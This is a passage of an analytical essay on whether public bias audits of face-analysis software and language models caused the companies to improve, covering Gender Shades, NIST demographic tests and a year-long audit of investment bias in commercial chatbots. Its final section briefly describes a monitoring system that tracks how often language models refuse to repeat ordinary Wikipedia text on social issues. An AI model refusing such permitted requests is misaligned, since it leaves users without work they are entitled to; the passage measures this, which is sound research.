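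People with disabilities were not among the groups that Gender Shades compared. Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, tested products from Amazon and Clarifai on 200 people with Down syndrome and 200 without. Both products classified 85% of the males with Down syndrome correctly, compared with 94% of other males for Amazon and 97% for Clarifai.

The samples are small, with 100 males in each group, and the pictures came from different sources. All the misclassified males with Down syndrome were children or teenagers, so an age difference between the groups could also explain some of the gap. But a high confidence threshold, which Amazon had recommended to police for face matching, would not have fully solved the problem. About 5% of the gender predictions for males with Down syndrome were wrong with at least 99% confidence. Amazon's software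 was correct with that much confidence for only 66% of them, compared with 90% of other males.

### From test scores to arrests

Even if a company fixed its software for every group and every kind of photograph, the people exposed to it might not be treated any better. By March 2026, there had been at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people, after face recognition misidentified someone, according to the Federation of American Scientists. These cases involved face matching, so more accurate gender classification could not have prevented them.

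Police decisions also contributed to errors. In one case, police searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and the software wrongly suggested Christopher Gatlin. Officers then steered the assault victim towards identifying Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail. In another case, the surveillance picture was too poor for the software to return any results, so a detective searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom he thought the suspect resembled.

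Rules for using facial recognition software help only if people follow them and the other evidence is sound. New York City's police treat a match as a lead that can't justify an arrest by itself. They still arrested Trevis Williams after the victim picked his photo in a lineup, even though she had first described a man eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter.

Where an organisation installs the software also affects who faces its errors. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, mainly in stores in non-white neighbourhoods. If the software had scanned nine million visits in those neighbourhoods and one million elsewhere, with one false alarm per 10,000 visits for every group, it would have raised 900 false alarms in those neighbourhoods and 100 elsewhere. Better accuracy can also encourage wider use. If the error rate halves while the number of searches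 triples, the number of mistakes rises by half.

Laboratory scores also tend to overstate how well a product works in practice. The best system on one NIST test missed about one in 500 true matches when comparing mugshots, but about one in 30 when comparing kiosk photographs with visa pictures. Surveillance pictures are usually of lower quality than mugshots or kiosk photographs.

### Whose faces fill the gap

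Developers often close an error gap by adding training pictures of the people their software misjudges. The people pictured may not have agreed to this, as with the Flickr photographs in IBM's Diversity in Faces collection. Someone who had posted a family photograph years earlier might have objected to how police or employers could use better face recognition.

Asking people first would avoid the problem, but it costs more and takes longer. Auditors face the same choice. FairFace's pictures also came from Flickr. Rondina and colleagues lacked the resources to photograph volunteers, so they used pictures from Google searches and stock-photo sites. They decided not to share the pictures because they couldn't tell whether the people in them had agreed. Parsheera and Jain also kept their election photographs private. Withholding pictures protects the people in them and makes it harder for companies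 to train on the test pictures, but it also makes it harder for other researchers to check or repeat the audit.

### Should every task be made more accurate?

Some people object to gender classification itself. None of the four products in the Indian audit classified any third-gender candidates correctly. More training pictures would not help a product that can output only "male" or "female", so its maker would have to redesign it or stop offering it.

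In the cricket study, Jaiswal and colleagues also trained Deepface to guess people's countries from their faces, to demonstrate possible misuse. With their best method, it was right for about 88% of cricketers from the Global North and 91% of those from the Global South. An auditor measuring accuracy might have considered this small gap a success, but the researchers consider the task itself flawed and mainly useful for surveillance, and they decided not to release the code.

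The usual reply is that accuracy matters as long as anyone uses the tool. Each of the wrongful arrests began with a false match, and human checking is a weak safeguard. People tend to struggle with the same faces that the software gets wrong, and they generally recognise faces of their own race better than those of other races. In some experiments, adding a person's judgement to the software's output made the results worse. A police force that won't give up face recognition will therefore harm fewer people with a more accurate system, provided it doesn't respond by searching more often or with worse pictures.

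Age estimation shows why both arguments matter. Governments have started requiring websites to check visitors' ages, and software that estimates age from a face is one way to do it. *The Folly of AI for Age Verification* (2025) argues that governments should not allow such systems until developers deal with serious fairness and reliability problems. In the tests by Rondina and colleagues, Clarifai's software estimated that some people with Down syndrome in their twenties and thirties were 3 to 9 years old. A website that relied on that estimate would treat them as children and lock them out.

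## Did the audits cause the gains?

The products audited in Gender Shades became much more accurate for darker-skinned women, and Microsoft's improvement carried over to other photographs. But vendors update their software often, so error rates might have fallen between 2017 and 2018 even without the audit.

### Comparing changes instead of scores

The usual way to estimate what an audit added is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the products that an audit named and subtracts the change, over the same period, in similar products that the audit left out:

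effect = (named companies' error after − before) − (unnamed companies' error after − before)

Suppose an audit names several vendors of passport-photo software, and their average error for darker-skinned women then falls from 30% to 8%. Over the same period, the average for comparable vendors outside the audit falls from 28% to 20%. The method estimates the audit's effect by subtracting the second drop from the first, which gives 22 − 8 = 14 percentage points.

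This method assumes a common trend, meaning that without the audit the named vendors would have improved by as many points as the others did. The two groups can start from different levels. But if the named vendors were already rebuilding their software when the auditors arrived, the estimated effect of the audit will include gains from that work. Nobody can test the assumption directly, but several rounds of scores from before the audit would help, because companies whose scores had moved together for years would probably have continued to do so.

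The method also assumes that the audit did not affect the vendors it left out. If those vendors read the published results and fixed their own products, the formula counts their progress as something that would have happened without the audit, so its estimate of the audit's effect is too low.

Raji and Buolamwini concede that Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades did not audit, have no scores from 2017, so nobody can compare their gains with those of the audited companies. According to a commentary published with a later version of their paper, the study does not prove that the audit caused the companies' response, but it does show that companies could reduce the bias.

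Even with complete data, five companies would be a very small sample. In August 2018 the three named companies had the three lowest error rates for darker-skinned women. If naming had no effect and the three had been chosen at random from the five, they would have had the three lowest rates one time in ten. But the auditors chose the companies deliberately.

### How bad Amazon and Kairos would have had to be

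The published figures allow a rough check on the missing scores, although neither audit paper makes this calculation. Between the two rounds, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 19.3 percentage points at Microsoft, 30.4 at Megvii and 17.7 at IBM, an average of 22.5. If progress in the technology explained all of this, and Amazon and Kairos had improved by the same average amount, Amazon's error rate for these women would have started near 54% before falling to the 31.37% measured in 2018. Kairos's would have started at 45%.

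Amazon's product would have been slightly less accurate than a coin toss for darker-skinned women, and Kairos's slightly more accurate. Even if their error rates had fallen only as much as IBM's, the smallest fall of the three, they would have started at about 49% and 40%. Both are higher than the worst error rate the auditors measured for this group in 2017, which was 34.7%.

A shared trend fits the figures less well if progress is proportional, so that a good upgrade halves whatever error rate it starts from. IBM's error rate roughly halved, and a similar fall at Amazon would imply a starting rate of about 64%. Falls as steep as those at Microsoft and Megvii would imply that Amazon started above 100%, which is impossible. All five companies may still have shared a smaller proportional improvement, but then something else has to explain most of the fall in error rates at Microsoft and Megvii.

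The table shows how the answer depends on where Amazon and Kairos started. All figures concern darker-skinned women.

| Assumed 2017 error at Amazon and Kairos | Their average improvement (points) | Named companies' average improvement (points) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as in 2018 | 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 34.7% at both, the worst score measured in 2017 | 7.8 | 22.5 | 14.7 |
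| 53.9% and 45.0% | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0 |

The middle row seems the most plausible of the three, if only because it doesn't require any product to have been worse than the worst one the auditors tested. On that assumption, a general trend could account for about a third of the named companies' improvement. The other two-thirds is how much more they improved than Amazon and Kairos. The audit may have caused that extra improvement, but each company may also have had its own reasons for a big upgrade that year.

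### The date of the second test

ITIF, a think tank, complained in its *Note to Press* (2019) that newspapers had presented old scores as current ones. It pointed out that face-analysis companies update their products regularly, and that both Kairos and Amazon had announced updates in the autumn of 2018, before the repeat audit became public.

The dates matter even more for deciding what caused the gains than for ITIF's argument about headlines. The auditors ran their second round on 21 August 2018. Microsoft and Megvii had released new versions eight weeks earlier. Kairos released one in October and Amazon in November. A test in May would have included only IBM's new version, and Microsoft and Megvii, the other two companies named in the audit, might have seemed to ignore it. A test in December might have found that all five had improved. If all five were improving their systems on different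 schedules, testing on a single date could make a difference in release dates look like an effect of being named.

Frequent updates also weaken the argument from speed. All three named companies released new versions within about six months of the private notice. But Matt Wood of AWS wrote in January 2019 that Amazon's Rekognition was on its fourth significant update, a little over two years after its launch, or roughly one every six or seven months. A company on that schedule will release something within seven months of almost any event. The 2018 releases were unusual in how much better they worked for the group that the audit had highlighted.

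Microsoft's and Megvii's releases came one day apart, on 26 and 27 June, so Megvii can't have trained a new classifier in response to Microsoft's. It may have been reacting to IBM's February release or to the audit itself, or the dates may be a coincidence.

Kairos had reasons besides the audit to change its software. Moore (2023) writes in *AI Frontiers*, an article for the company's website, that Kairos had licensed much of its core technology from other vendors since 2012 and had always wanted to build its own. His team redesigned the whole system, collecting faces from several continents, generating synthetic ones, and bringing in a Singapore start-up called Untangle to examine which parts of a face the model relied on. The article is dated 2023, but it mentions "over 6 years of doing business" and an interim chief executive, Melissa Doval, which places the events in 2018. So the software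 that misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women in August 2018 may have been largely another vendor's, and Kairos may already have been about to replace it.

Doval gave a different reason, telling the *New York Times* that Buolamwini's work inspired the October release, according to *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased*, SBS's reprint of the newspaper's story. Both accounts can be true, since a company that is rebuilding its software anyway can still take an audit into account. If Doval was right, Gender Shades influenced a company it had not named, and comparing named with unnamed companies would understate the audit's effect.

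### What the companies knew and when they started

Buolamwini and Gebru tested the products in April and May 2017 and told the companies on 19 December. Any improvement during the roughly seven months in between had nothing to do with the audit. The second round of testing measured the change over about fifteen months, and the companies knew about the audit for only the last eight. Nobody retested the products just before the companies were told, so it is unclear whether the scores had already changed by then.

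IBM is the clearest case of work that began early. When it replied to Buolamwini and Gebru, it told them it had already spent nine months on the new version. If that is true, most of the engineering came before the notice. The audit may still have affected which errors IBM checked for and how soon it released the new version. IBM also had an incentive to say it had started early, because a company looks better if it finds a fault before outsiders do. It gave no dated records to confirm this.

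The evidence that the audit caused the gains is stronger for Microsoft. Although its first reply mentioned earlier steps, Microsoft presented the June 2018 release as an answer to "recent concerns" about gender classification and skin tone, and linked to Gender Shades at the end of the announcement. Its new training data is also what one would expect from a team working on the fault the auditors described. But the engineers might have done the same work without the audit, perhaps later, and Microsoft could gain some goodwill by presenting the release as a response to criticism.

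Megvii made no such statement, at least in English. On 27 June, Fortune (2018) reported that the company had not publicly commented on whether it would improve its gender classifier in response to the study. Megvii released the improved version the same day. Its classifier had the largest drop in error rate, in percentage points, but the least documentary evidence linking the improvement to the audit.

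### Where the errors fell

Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, the group that the audit had publicised, which looks like a sign of its influence.

But a general upgrade would produce a similar pattern, because the products had made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women and almost none on lighter-skinned men. A fairer comparison is the share of its mistakes that each company eliminated. The counts below are estimates from the published percentages and assume that the software classified every face.

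| Company | Mistakes on darker-skinned women, 2017 → 2018 | Reduction | Mistakes on everyone else, 2017 → 2018 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 94 → 46 | 51% | 60 → 10 | 83% |
| Microsoft | 56 → 4 | 93% | 22 → 2 | 91% |
| Face++ | 93 → 11 | 88% | 32 → 9 | 72% |

IBM's software improved proportionally more for everyone else than for darker-skinned women, whose share of its mistakes rose from about 61% to 82%. This would be odd if IBM had built the new version mainly to answer the audit, but it fits the company's account of a general rebuild. Microsoft's software improved about equally for both groups. Only Face++ improved proportionally more for darker-skinned women, and because it had just nine remaining mistakes on everyone else, a few more or fewer would change this comparison.

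The concentration of gains in the worst-served group is much weaker evidence of the audit's influence than it first appears. But none of this is strong evidence against that influence. The last few errors may be the hardest to remove, and a company that wanted to help darker-skinned women might well do so by improving its whole classifier.

### Amazon before and after it was named

Amazon's results are probably not good evidence that naming a company leads it to improve. In October 2019, nine months after the repeat audit publicly named Amazon, its gender classification gap on photographs of celebrities was only half a point, compared with about 19 points for Clarifai, which neither Gender Shades audit had covered. That difference would support the case for naming if Amazon had fixed its software after January 2019, but the order of events makes this doubtful.

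| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About late June 2018 | Buolamwini sends Amazon preliminary results |
| 26 July 2018 | The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) publishes its own test of Amazon's face matching |
| 21 August 2018 | The auditors run the second round |
| 21 November 2018 | Amazon updates Rekognition, including its gender feature |
| 24 January 2019 | The repeat audit becomes public and names Amazon |
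| 13 August 2019 | Amazon announces a further improvement in gender classification |
| October 2019 | Raji, Gebru and colleagues test the software on celebrities |

Buolamwini told the *New York Times* in January 2019 that she had sent Amazon a private warning seven months earlier. According to SBS, she received no answer, and when she and Raji retested the software a couple of months later, it had not improved. Two months is a short time in which to judge whether a private warning works. IBM, which had a new version nearly ready, took 66 days after its notice, and Microsoft and Megvii took more than six months.

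Amazon released its update about five months after the letter. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition announces updates to its face detection, analysis, and recognition capabilities* (2018) promised "improved age, gender, and emotion attributes" without giving any figures. It gave figures for other features, reporting that the new version found 40% more of the faces that the old one had missed in difficult pictures, made half as many false detections, and returned 30% more correct best matches in searches of large collections. The announcement does not mention skin tone, differences between groups of people, or any audit. It describes an upgrade to the whole product, of which gender classification was a small part.

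According to Wood, the November version classified gender about equally well across six ethnic groups. If that is right, Amazon had closed most of its gap two months before Buolamwini and Raji's repeat audit publicly named the company, so the public naming cannot have been the cause. The cause could have been their private letter or Amazon's ordinary schedule of updates.

Amazon was also under pressure from other critics. In *Amazon’s Facial Recognition Wrongly Identifies 28 Lawmakers, A.C.L.U. Says*, Singer (2018) reported that the A.C.L.U. had used Amazon's software to compare photographs of federal lawmakers with pictures of people charged with crimes. The software wrongly matched 28 lawmakers, including John Lewis and Bobby Rush, both members of the Congressional Black Caucus. The test concerned face matching, not gender classification, but the national press covered it four months before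 an update to both functions. At the same time, shareholders, employees and members of Congress were criticising Amazon over sales to police.

Amazon's next release came after the audit had named the company. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes Amazon's statement that it had "further improved the accuracy of gender identification". The campaign group Fight for the Future (2019) dates the announcement to 13 August. The August release might explain some of the good result in October, but testing this would have required running the versions from before and after the release on the same photographs.

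Clarifai is also a weak comparison. It is a much smaller company than Amazon, and there is no earlier score for it on this test. Its large gap shows that accurate gender classification was still not universal among commercial products in late 2019. It doesn't show whether Clarifai would have fixed the problem if an earlier audit had named the company.

### Referees and factories

Researchers outside AI have separated the effect of scrutiny from other changes more convincingly. One case involved scrutiny of NBA basketball referees. Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers had studied fouls in the league from 1991 to 2004. The NBA assigned its three-person crews without regard to the players' race, so whether a player met mostly white or mostly Black referees was close to chance. Compared with white players, Black players received about 2.5 to 4.5% more fouls when all three referees were white than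 when none were.

The *New York Times* reported the finding on its front page in May 2007. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, Devin Pope, Price and Wolfers (2018) analysed new seasons from before and after the coverage. The bias persisted in the seasons between the end of the original data and the story, but the researchers could no longer detect it in the three seasons from 2007 to 2010. League officials told the researchers that the league had not discussed the study with referees or changed how it trained or rewarded them. The researchers concluded that the referees had probably corrected themselves once they knew about the finding.

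This study is much stronger than the Gender Shades comparison because it has new data from just before the publicity. Those data show that the bias had not been fading on its own and that the original finding was not a fluke. But every referee in the league heard the news at once, and there was no similar league without the publicity to compare them with. A betting scandal involving a referee also broke that July and increased scrutiny of all referees.

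The result makes it more believable that publicity can reduce bias without a fine or a court order. It is weaker evidence of how quickly a company will act, because a referee can start judging differently the next evening, while fixing biased software requires someone to decide to pay for new data, retrain the model and persuade customers to install it. Companies also have more ways to respond than referees do, including disputing the study or closing off access.

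*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that is closer to the situation of a company that hires an auditor. The state required certain factories to have their pollution audited every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles. According to independent measurements, 59% did.

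The researchers randomly moved 233 of 473 factories to a new scheme. They assigned its auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. Over the two years, auditors in the new scheme were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard.

The trial is best known for that improvement in honesty, but it also measured the factories' pollution. Factories in the new scheme cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings between factories. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters. Because a lottery assigned the factories to the two groups, the researchers did not have to assume that both would otherwise have followed the same trend.

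The experiment compared two kinds of audit, so it cannot show how much an audit achieves compared with none. It also changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether the choice of auditor, the source of the fee or the repeat measurements mattered most. The reports went to a state regulator that could order a factory to close, whereas a company that hires an auditor to test its hiring software for bias often faces no comparable threat. The finding most likely to apply to AI audits is that a client may have little reason to fix anything when its auditor depends on it for work, and that changing this arrangement can improve the client's conduct when an authority is ready to act on the report.

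### An experiment that could settle the question

A research team could run a similar lottery for bias audits. The team would test every company selling a given product on the same day, shortly before contacting any of them, and preferably on two or three earlier dates too. Such scores would have provided a baseline for Amazon and Kairos and shown IBM's progress before December 2017.

The lottery would then set the order in which the team names companies. The team might publish one group's results immediately, another's after six months and the last group's after a year, while continuing to test all of them. The companies not yet named would show how fast products improve without publicity. Because the order is random, a company's size or willingness to talk about bias would not affect when it is named.

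Gender Shades combined private notice with a newspaper story, a website and, as SBS describes, YouTube videos in which the software misclassified famous Black women such as Michelle Obama. The experiment could separate the effect of private notice from that of publicity by sending some companies only a private report. Suppose error rates for the worst-served group then fell by 20 points at the companies named publicly, by 18 at those told privately and by 5 at those not yet contacted. Learning about the fault would account for about 13 points and publicity for 2 more.

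The team would need more than five companies. If it had eight and named four at first, the chance of a perfect split between named and unnamed companies by luck would be one in 70. If it had twelve and named six, the chance would be one in 924. Few markets have that many sellers of gender classification, but NIST has tested nearly 200 face recognition algorithms, so an experiment on face matching would be feasible.

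Some of the unnamed companies would read the news and react, as Kairos says it did. To measure this, the team could test each company on two tasks and let the lottery decide which result to publish. If companies improved only on the published task, that would suggest they were responding to the specific criticism. If they improved equally on both, the team would have to compare those gains with changes in a product from a separate market, such as speech recognition, where no one had recently published an audit.

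Delaying publication also prolongs the harm from a fault that the auditors know about. If the software could lead to a wrongful arrest, the team should tell every company immediately and randomise only the publicity. For software that sorts holiday photographs, a delay of a few months would do much less harm.

Each round would use a hidden test set of photographs of new people from the same sources, and the team would keep its counting rules fixed throughout.

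Finally, each company would deposit dated change records with a neutral body before the first results came out, and add to them during the study. The records would cover when engineers noticed a fault, when they ordered new training data, which groups they tested and why managers approved a release. In Gender Shades, such records could have shown whether IBM really began its rebuild in spring 2017 and whether Amazon's engineers ever saw Buolamwini's letter. An uninvited auditor can't demand these records, but a government department that buys the software could require them in the contract.

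## Do gains last when systems keep changing?

Companies have since updated or withdrawn most of the software in the Gender Shades audits. An audit measures one version of a product, so a gain it records may grow, shrink or disappear in the next version.

How much this matters depends partly on who decides when the software changes. A police force that buys a face recognition algorithm can keep it until it pays for a newer one. A company that builds a hiring tool on a commercial language model has much less control, because the provider can replace the model at any time. Researchers have repeated tests on both kinds of system, though for far longer on face recognition.

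### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST tests algorithms that developers choose to submit, using its private photographs, and publishes the results under each developer's name. Companies can submit new versions, so some can be followed for years.

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and gives any two photographs a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software treats every pair that reaches it as the same person. It can miss a true match, or it can match two different people. The false match rate measures the second kind of error:

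false match rate = wrongly matched pairs ÷ all pairs of different people compared

If the software compares 100,000 pairs of strangers and matches three of them, its false match rate is 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000.

Most operators use one threshold for everyone. At an airport, the overall false match rate might look safe even if one group's rate is 50 times another's. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, criticise academic studies that compare groups at equal false match rates. That method in effect gives each group its own threshold, which hides the difference people would experience in practice.

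### The 2019 baseline

Later comparisons usually start from NIST's December 2019 report, which covers 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The researchers ran the algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from US mugshots, visa files, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings.

Gender Shades probably helped prompt this test. Grother and colleagues write that people had widely cited two studies of gender classification, evidently the two Gender Shades audits, as evidence against face recognition. They wanted to measure any similar effects in face recognition itself. If so, the audits led to a much larger test of a task they had not covered, and comparing gender classification scores would not reveal that kind of influence.

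False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. On the immigration portraits, rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms from China instead had low rates for East Asian faces. On the mugshots, rates were highest for American Indians. Rates were higher for women than for men, and higher for children and elderly people than for middle-aged adults. Rates of missed matches varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

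Large gaps were avoidable even then. Some developers submitted very accurate search algorithms for which the researchers could detect no difference in false matches between groups.

### How to tell whether the gap has closed

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page about these tests, lists a July 2022 follow-up report on how to summarise demographic differences. The page also has a table of results for individual algorithms, which NIST last updated on 5 March 2025.

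For this table, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000. It then measures the rate for each group, defined by sex, five age ranges and five regions of birth. Each comparison pairs two people from the same group, who are more likely to look alike than two people chosen at random. The worst-to-best ratio is the highest group false match rate divided by the lowest.

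NIST fixes the overall false match rate, so improvements in an algorithm mainly appear as fewer missed true matches. Its worst-to-best ratio falls only if the developer also makes false match rates more even across groups. Overall accuracy could therefore improve for years while the ratio stayed the same.

Suppose a developer submits one algorithm in 2018 and another in 2026.

| Invented figures | 2018 algorithm | 2026 algorithm |
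|---|---|---|
| True matches missed | 4% | 0.4% |
| False match rate, best-served group | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| False match rate, worst-served group | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Worst-to-best ratio | 100 | 50 |

The share of missed matches has fallen by 90%, but the ratio has only halved. In 80,000 comparisons of strangers from the worst-served group, the old algorithm would make about 80 false matches and the new one about 50. For the best-served group, each algorithm would make about one.

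Companies often leave out half of this comparison in their announcements. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported that its latest search algorithm made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 submission. For fairness, it reported only a place in the "top tier", so a buyer could not tell whether the gap between groups had also narrowed. The 2026 result does not form a trend with the company's 2022 fairness claim, reported by Biometric Update, because that claim was about checking one face against another, not searching large collections.

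The worst-to-best ratio also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on the group with the lowest error rate. If the worst-served group's error rate stays at 1 in 2,000 while the best-served group's falls from 2 in a million to 1 in a million, the ratio doubles from 250 to 500, although nobody is worse off.

NIST therefore also compares the worst rate with two averages. If three groups have rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the worst rate is 100 times the best, 10 times the geometric mean (the cube root of the three rates multiplied together) and 2.7 times the ordinary average. A developer that reported the 100 one year and the 2.7 the next would seem to have almost eliminated its gap, even if no group's rate had changed.

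### What had changed by 2026

Grother (2026) described "broad durable gains" in accuracy in a June talk, *Face Recognition: A Solved Problem?* His main example was a chart of algorithms from 2017 to 2026 by Rank One Computing, a Denver company. He also compared four algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Both 2014 algorithms failed to match the photographs, and one gave a score so low that nearly half of all pairs of strangers would score at least as high. The algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach.

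Grother answered the question in his subtitle with a conditional yes. He wrote that a search with a leading recent algorithm will succeed if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is good enough. His other caveats included demographics, twins, partly hidden faces and deliberate attacks.

The demographic differences are large. Among men aged 20 to 35, a recent algorithm from Innovatrics wrongly matched strangers in about 1 in 24,000 comparisons for men born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 for men born in Ghana, a rate about 15 times as high. These figures exclude women and older people, for whom the 2019 report found higher rates.

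The talk summary *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation* (Liguori, 2026) gives error rates from about 1 in 16,000 for some people to 1 in 72 for others, a ratio of more than 200. Two years earlier, Grother (2024) listed false positives across demographic groups as a problem many developers had not solved.

These figures show that overall accuracy has improved more reliably than equality between groups. They come from different algorithms and groups, so they can't show how fast the typical gap has changed since 2019. The best results of 2019 suggest that developers can reduce a gap and keep it small, but a buyer can't assume that an accurate new algorithm will have a small gap.

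The gains may also take a long time to reach people. Grother warned about the continued use of old algorithms, and an improvement made in 2026 doesn't help someone if the police run their photograph through software from 2017.

Age creates another gap. In a test on photographs of travellers, Clearview AI's 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of the females and 22.3% of the males whose stored photographs had been taken ten years earlier, when they were in their early teens.

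NIST also tests software that estimates people's ages from their faces. Biometric Update reported that in the May 2026 results, Innovatrics reduced its average error for East African men and women to less than 3.5 years, and Cognitec also reduced its error for East African women. An Entrust algorithm had the lowest false negative rate so far for females, 6.0%, where a false negative means failing to recognise that someone meets an age requirement. Its rate for males was 12.8%, the second-lowest so far but still about twice the rate for females.

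### Why falling errors do not show that testing works

NIST's tests may have contributed to this progress. Developers know that NIST will publish their scores under their names, and some advertise good results. The 2019 report also came with more than 1,200 pages of charts, partly so that developers could see where their algorithms did badly. But NIST did not investigate what caused the differences between groups, and its results can't show what developers would have done without the tests.

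Accuracy was already improving before NIST published its demographic results in 2019. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 30% more accurate now than in 2010* describes a 2014 NIST report that covered algorithms from 16 organisations. The 2019 results can't have caused those gains, but the gains also don't show how fast the technology would have improved without public testing, because NIST was already testing overall accuracy.

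NIST also has no untested group for comparison, because it scores only the algorithms that developers submit. Vendors that don't submit algorithms may improve just as quickly, or not at all.

Voluntary testing can make algorithms appear to improve when they haven't. Suppose ten developers submit algorithms, five with a worst-to-best ratio of 20 and five with a ratio of 100. The average is 60. If the five with the higher ratio stop submitting, the average falls to 20 although no algorithm has changed. Tracking each developer separately avoids this error, but it doesn't separate the effect of testing from that of better training data or methods.

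NIST runs the algorithms itself, so it could use the same photographs to test each developer's versions from before and after December 2019. If the ratios had barely changed for years and then fell soon after publication, the case that publication had an effect would be stronger, especially if overall accuracy had kept improving at the same pace as before.

A pause in testing is less informative. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported one in 2025, but developers probably expected the tests to resume and so had little reason to change their plans.

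### Four language models, one year later

An algorithm submitted to NIST stays the same, so later researchers know which system the scores describe. They rarely have that certainty with language models. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same bias test on commercial language models in three rounds over 13 months, with 248,400 calls in total.

In each call, a model read a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. Facchini kept the pitch the same and changed the founder's name, pronouns and university. The names suggested a gender and one of six origins. The university was either famous, such as Harvard or Oxford, or a less prestigious one in the same country, such as Utah or Sussex. Each full run of the test had 5,400 calls, 25 for each of 216 founder profiles.

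The first round, on 14 September 2025, covered four models. When Facchini returned exactly a year later, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service. A month after that, OpenAI announced that it would shut the model down.

| Provider | Notice promised for standard models | What happened to the 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months' notice of a shutdown on 14 January 2027 |
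| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash: shut down on 1 June 2026 after about 3.5 months' notice |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large: retired on 31 May 2026 after 3 months' notice |
| Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek model | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: removed from the service Facchini had used on 14 May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No model in the 2025 round |

The promised notice ranged from zero to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice that their documentation promised, although OpenAI's policy allows less for safety or legal reasons. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or a set notice period for model changes. Providers make their promises of notice in documentation that they can edit at any time.

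The bias persisted as the models changed. In all 16 model runs, founders from famous universities received more money on average. In October 2026, Facchini tested six models on six pitches from different industries, and the preference was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

This preference was useful for the study because it was large and common enough to follow over time. Facchini does not argue that it is unfair, since investors may have economic reasons to value an elite degree. The models also gave more money to founders with women's names in all 16 runs, which many people would consider a more serious matter for an audit.

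### The same bias in a different size and place

GPT-4.1 gave founders from famous universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders in September 2025, and €12,966 more a year later. Relative to the spread of the amounts, the gap shrank to about four-fifths of its original size, and it had barely changed five weeks later.

The model's behaviour probably did change, but the evidence is not conclusive for the university preference alone. Facchini compared nine effects, including those of gender and origin, and the overall pattern changed by more than chance would explain. After correcting for the small number of founder names and for the nine comparisons, no single effect showed a statistically significant change. Facchini also had no record of which model answered in 2025. OpenAI may have changed how it ran GPT-4.1 or served a different model under that name.

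DeepSeek's newer model shows how a bias can shift from how much founders receive to whether they are funded at all. In 2025 the older model was 7 percentage points more likely to fund founders from famous universities than other founders, and in 2026 its successor was 33 points more likely. But among founders who received funding, the difference in the average amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who measured only that difference would have reported that the bias had shrunk by more than two-thirds. When founders who received nothing were included, the difference in average funding more than doubled, from €31,421 to €75,055.

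Facchini cites a similar case from ride-sharing. After platforms changed what drivers could see about a passenger requesting a ride, researchers found no discrimination at the request stage but found it in cancellations after drivers had accepted.

The unit of measurement can also change the conclusion. One common measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the individual amounts vary. Mistral's gap fell from €24,084 to €19,691, but d rose from 0.23 to 0.51 because the standard deviation fell from about €106,000 to €39,000:

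24,084 ÷ 106,000 ≈ 0.23 and 19,691 ÷ 39,000 ≈ 0.50

The small remaining difference comes from rounding. The preference had more than doubled by one measure and fallen by almost a fifth by the other, though the fall was too small for Facchini to distinguish from chance. An auditor should choose the measure before the second round, and when the outcome is an amount of money, it makes sense to report the gap in euros as well.

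Some results changed within weeks. The preference of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations between September and October 2026, under the same model name. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also been 0.27 in one half of a single run and 0.42 in the other. Facchini repeated each model's test only once, so these differences may be lasting changes or ordinary variation.

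None of this tests whether publishing an audit makes a model fairer. Facchini did not compare companies named in an audit with companies left out of it, and no provider had promised to remove the university preference. The study shows that a bias can persist when a provider replaces its model, but not whether a fix would also persist. To find out, a researcher would have to identify a bias that a provider had fixed after a public audit, then test the provider's next few models for it.

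### Watching a model every two weeks

More frequent tests can catch changes that a yearly audit would miss. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tests language models about every two weeks. It asks them to repeat text from 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and records how often they refuse. The researchers used the same version of each page every time, so later edits to Wikipedia could not affect the results.

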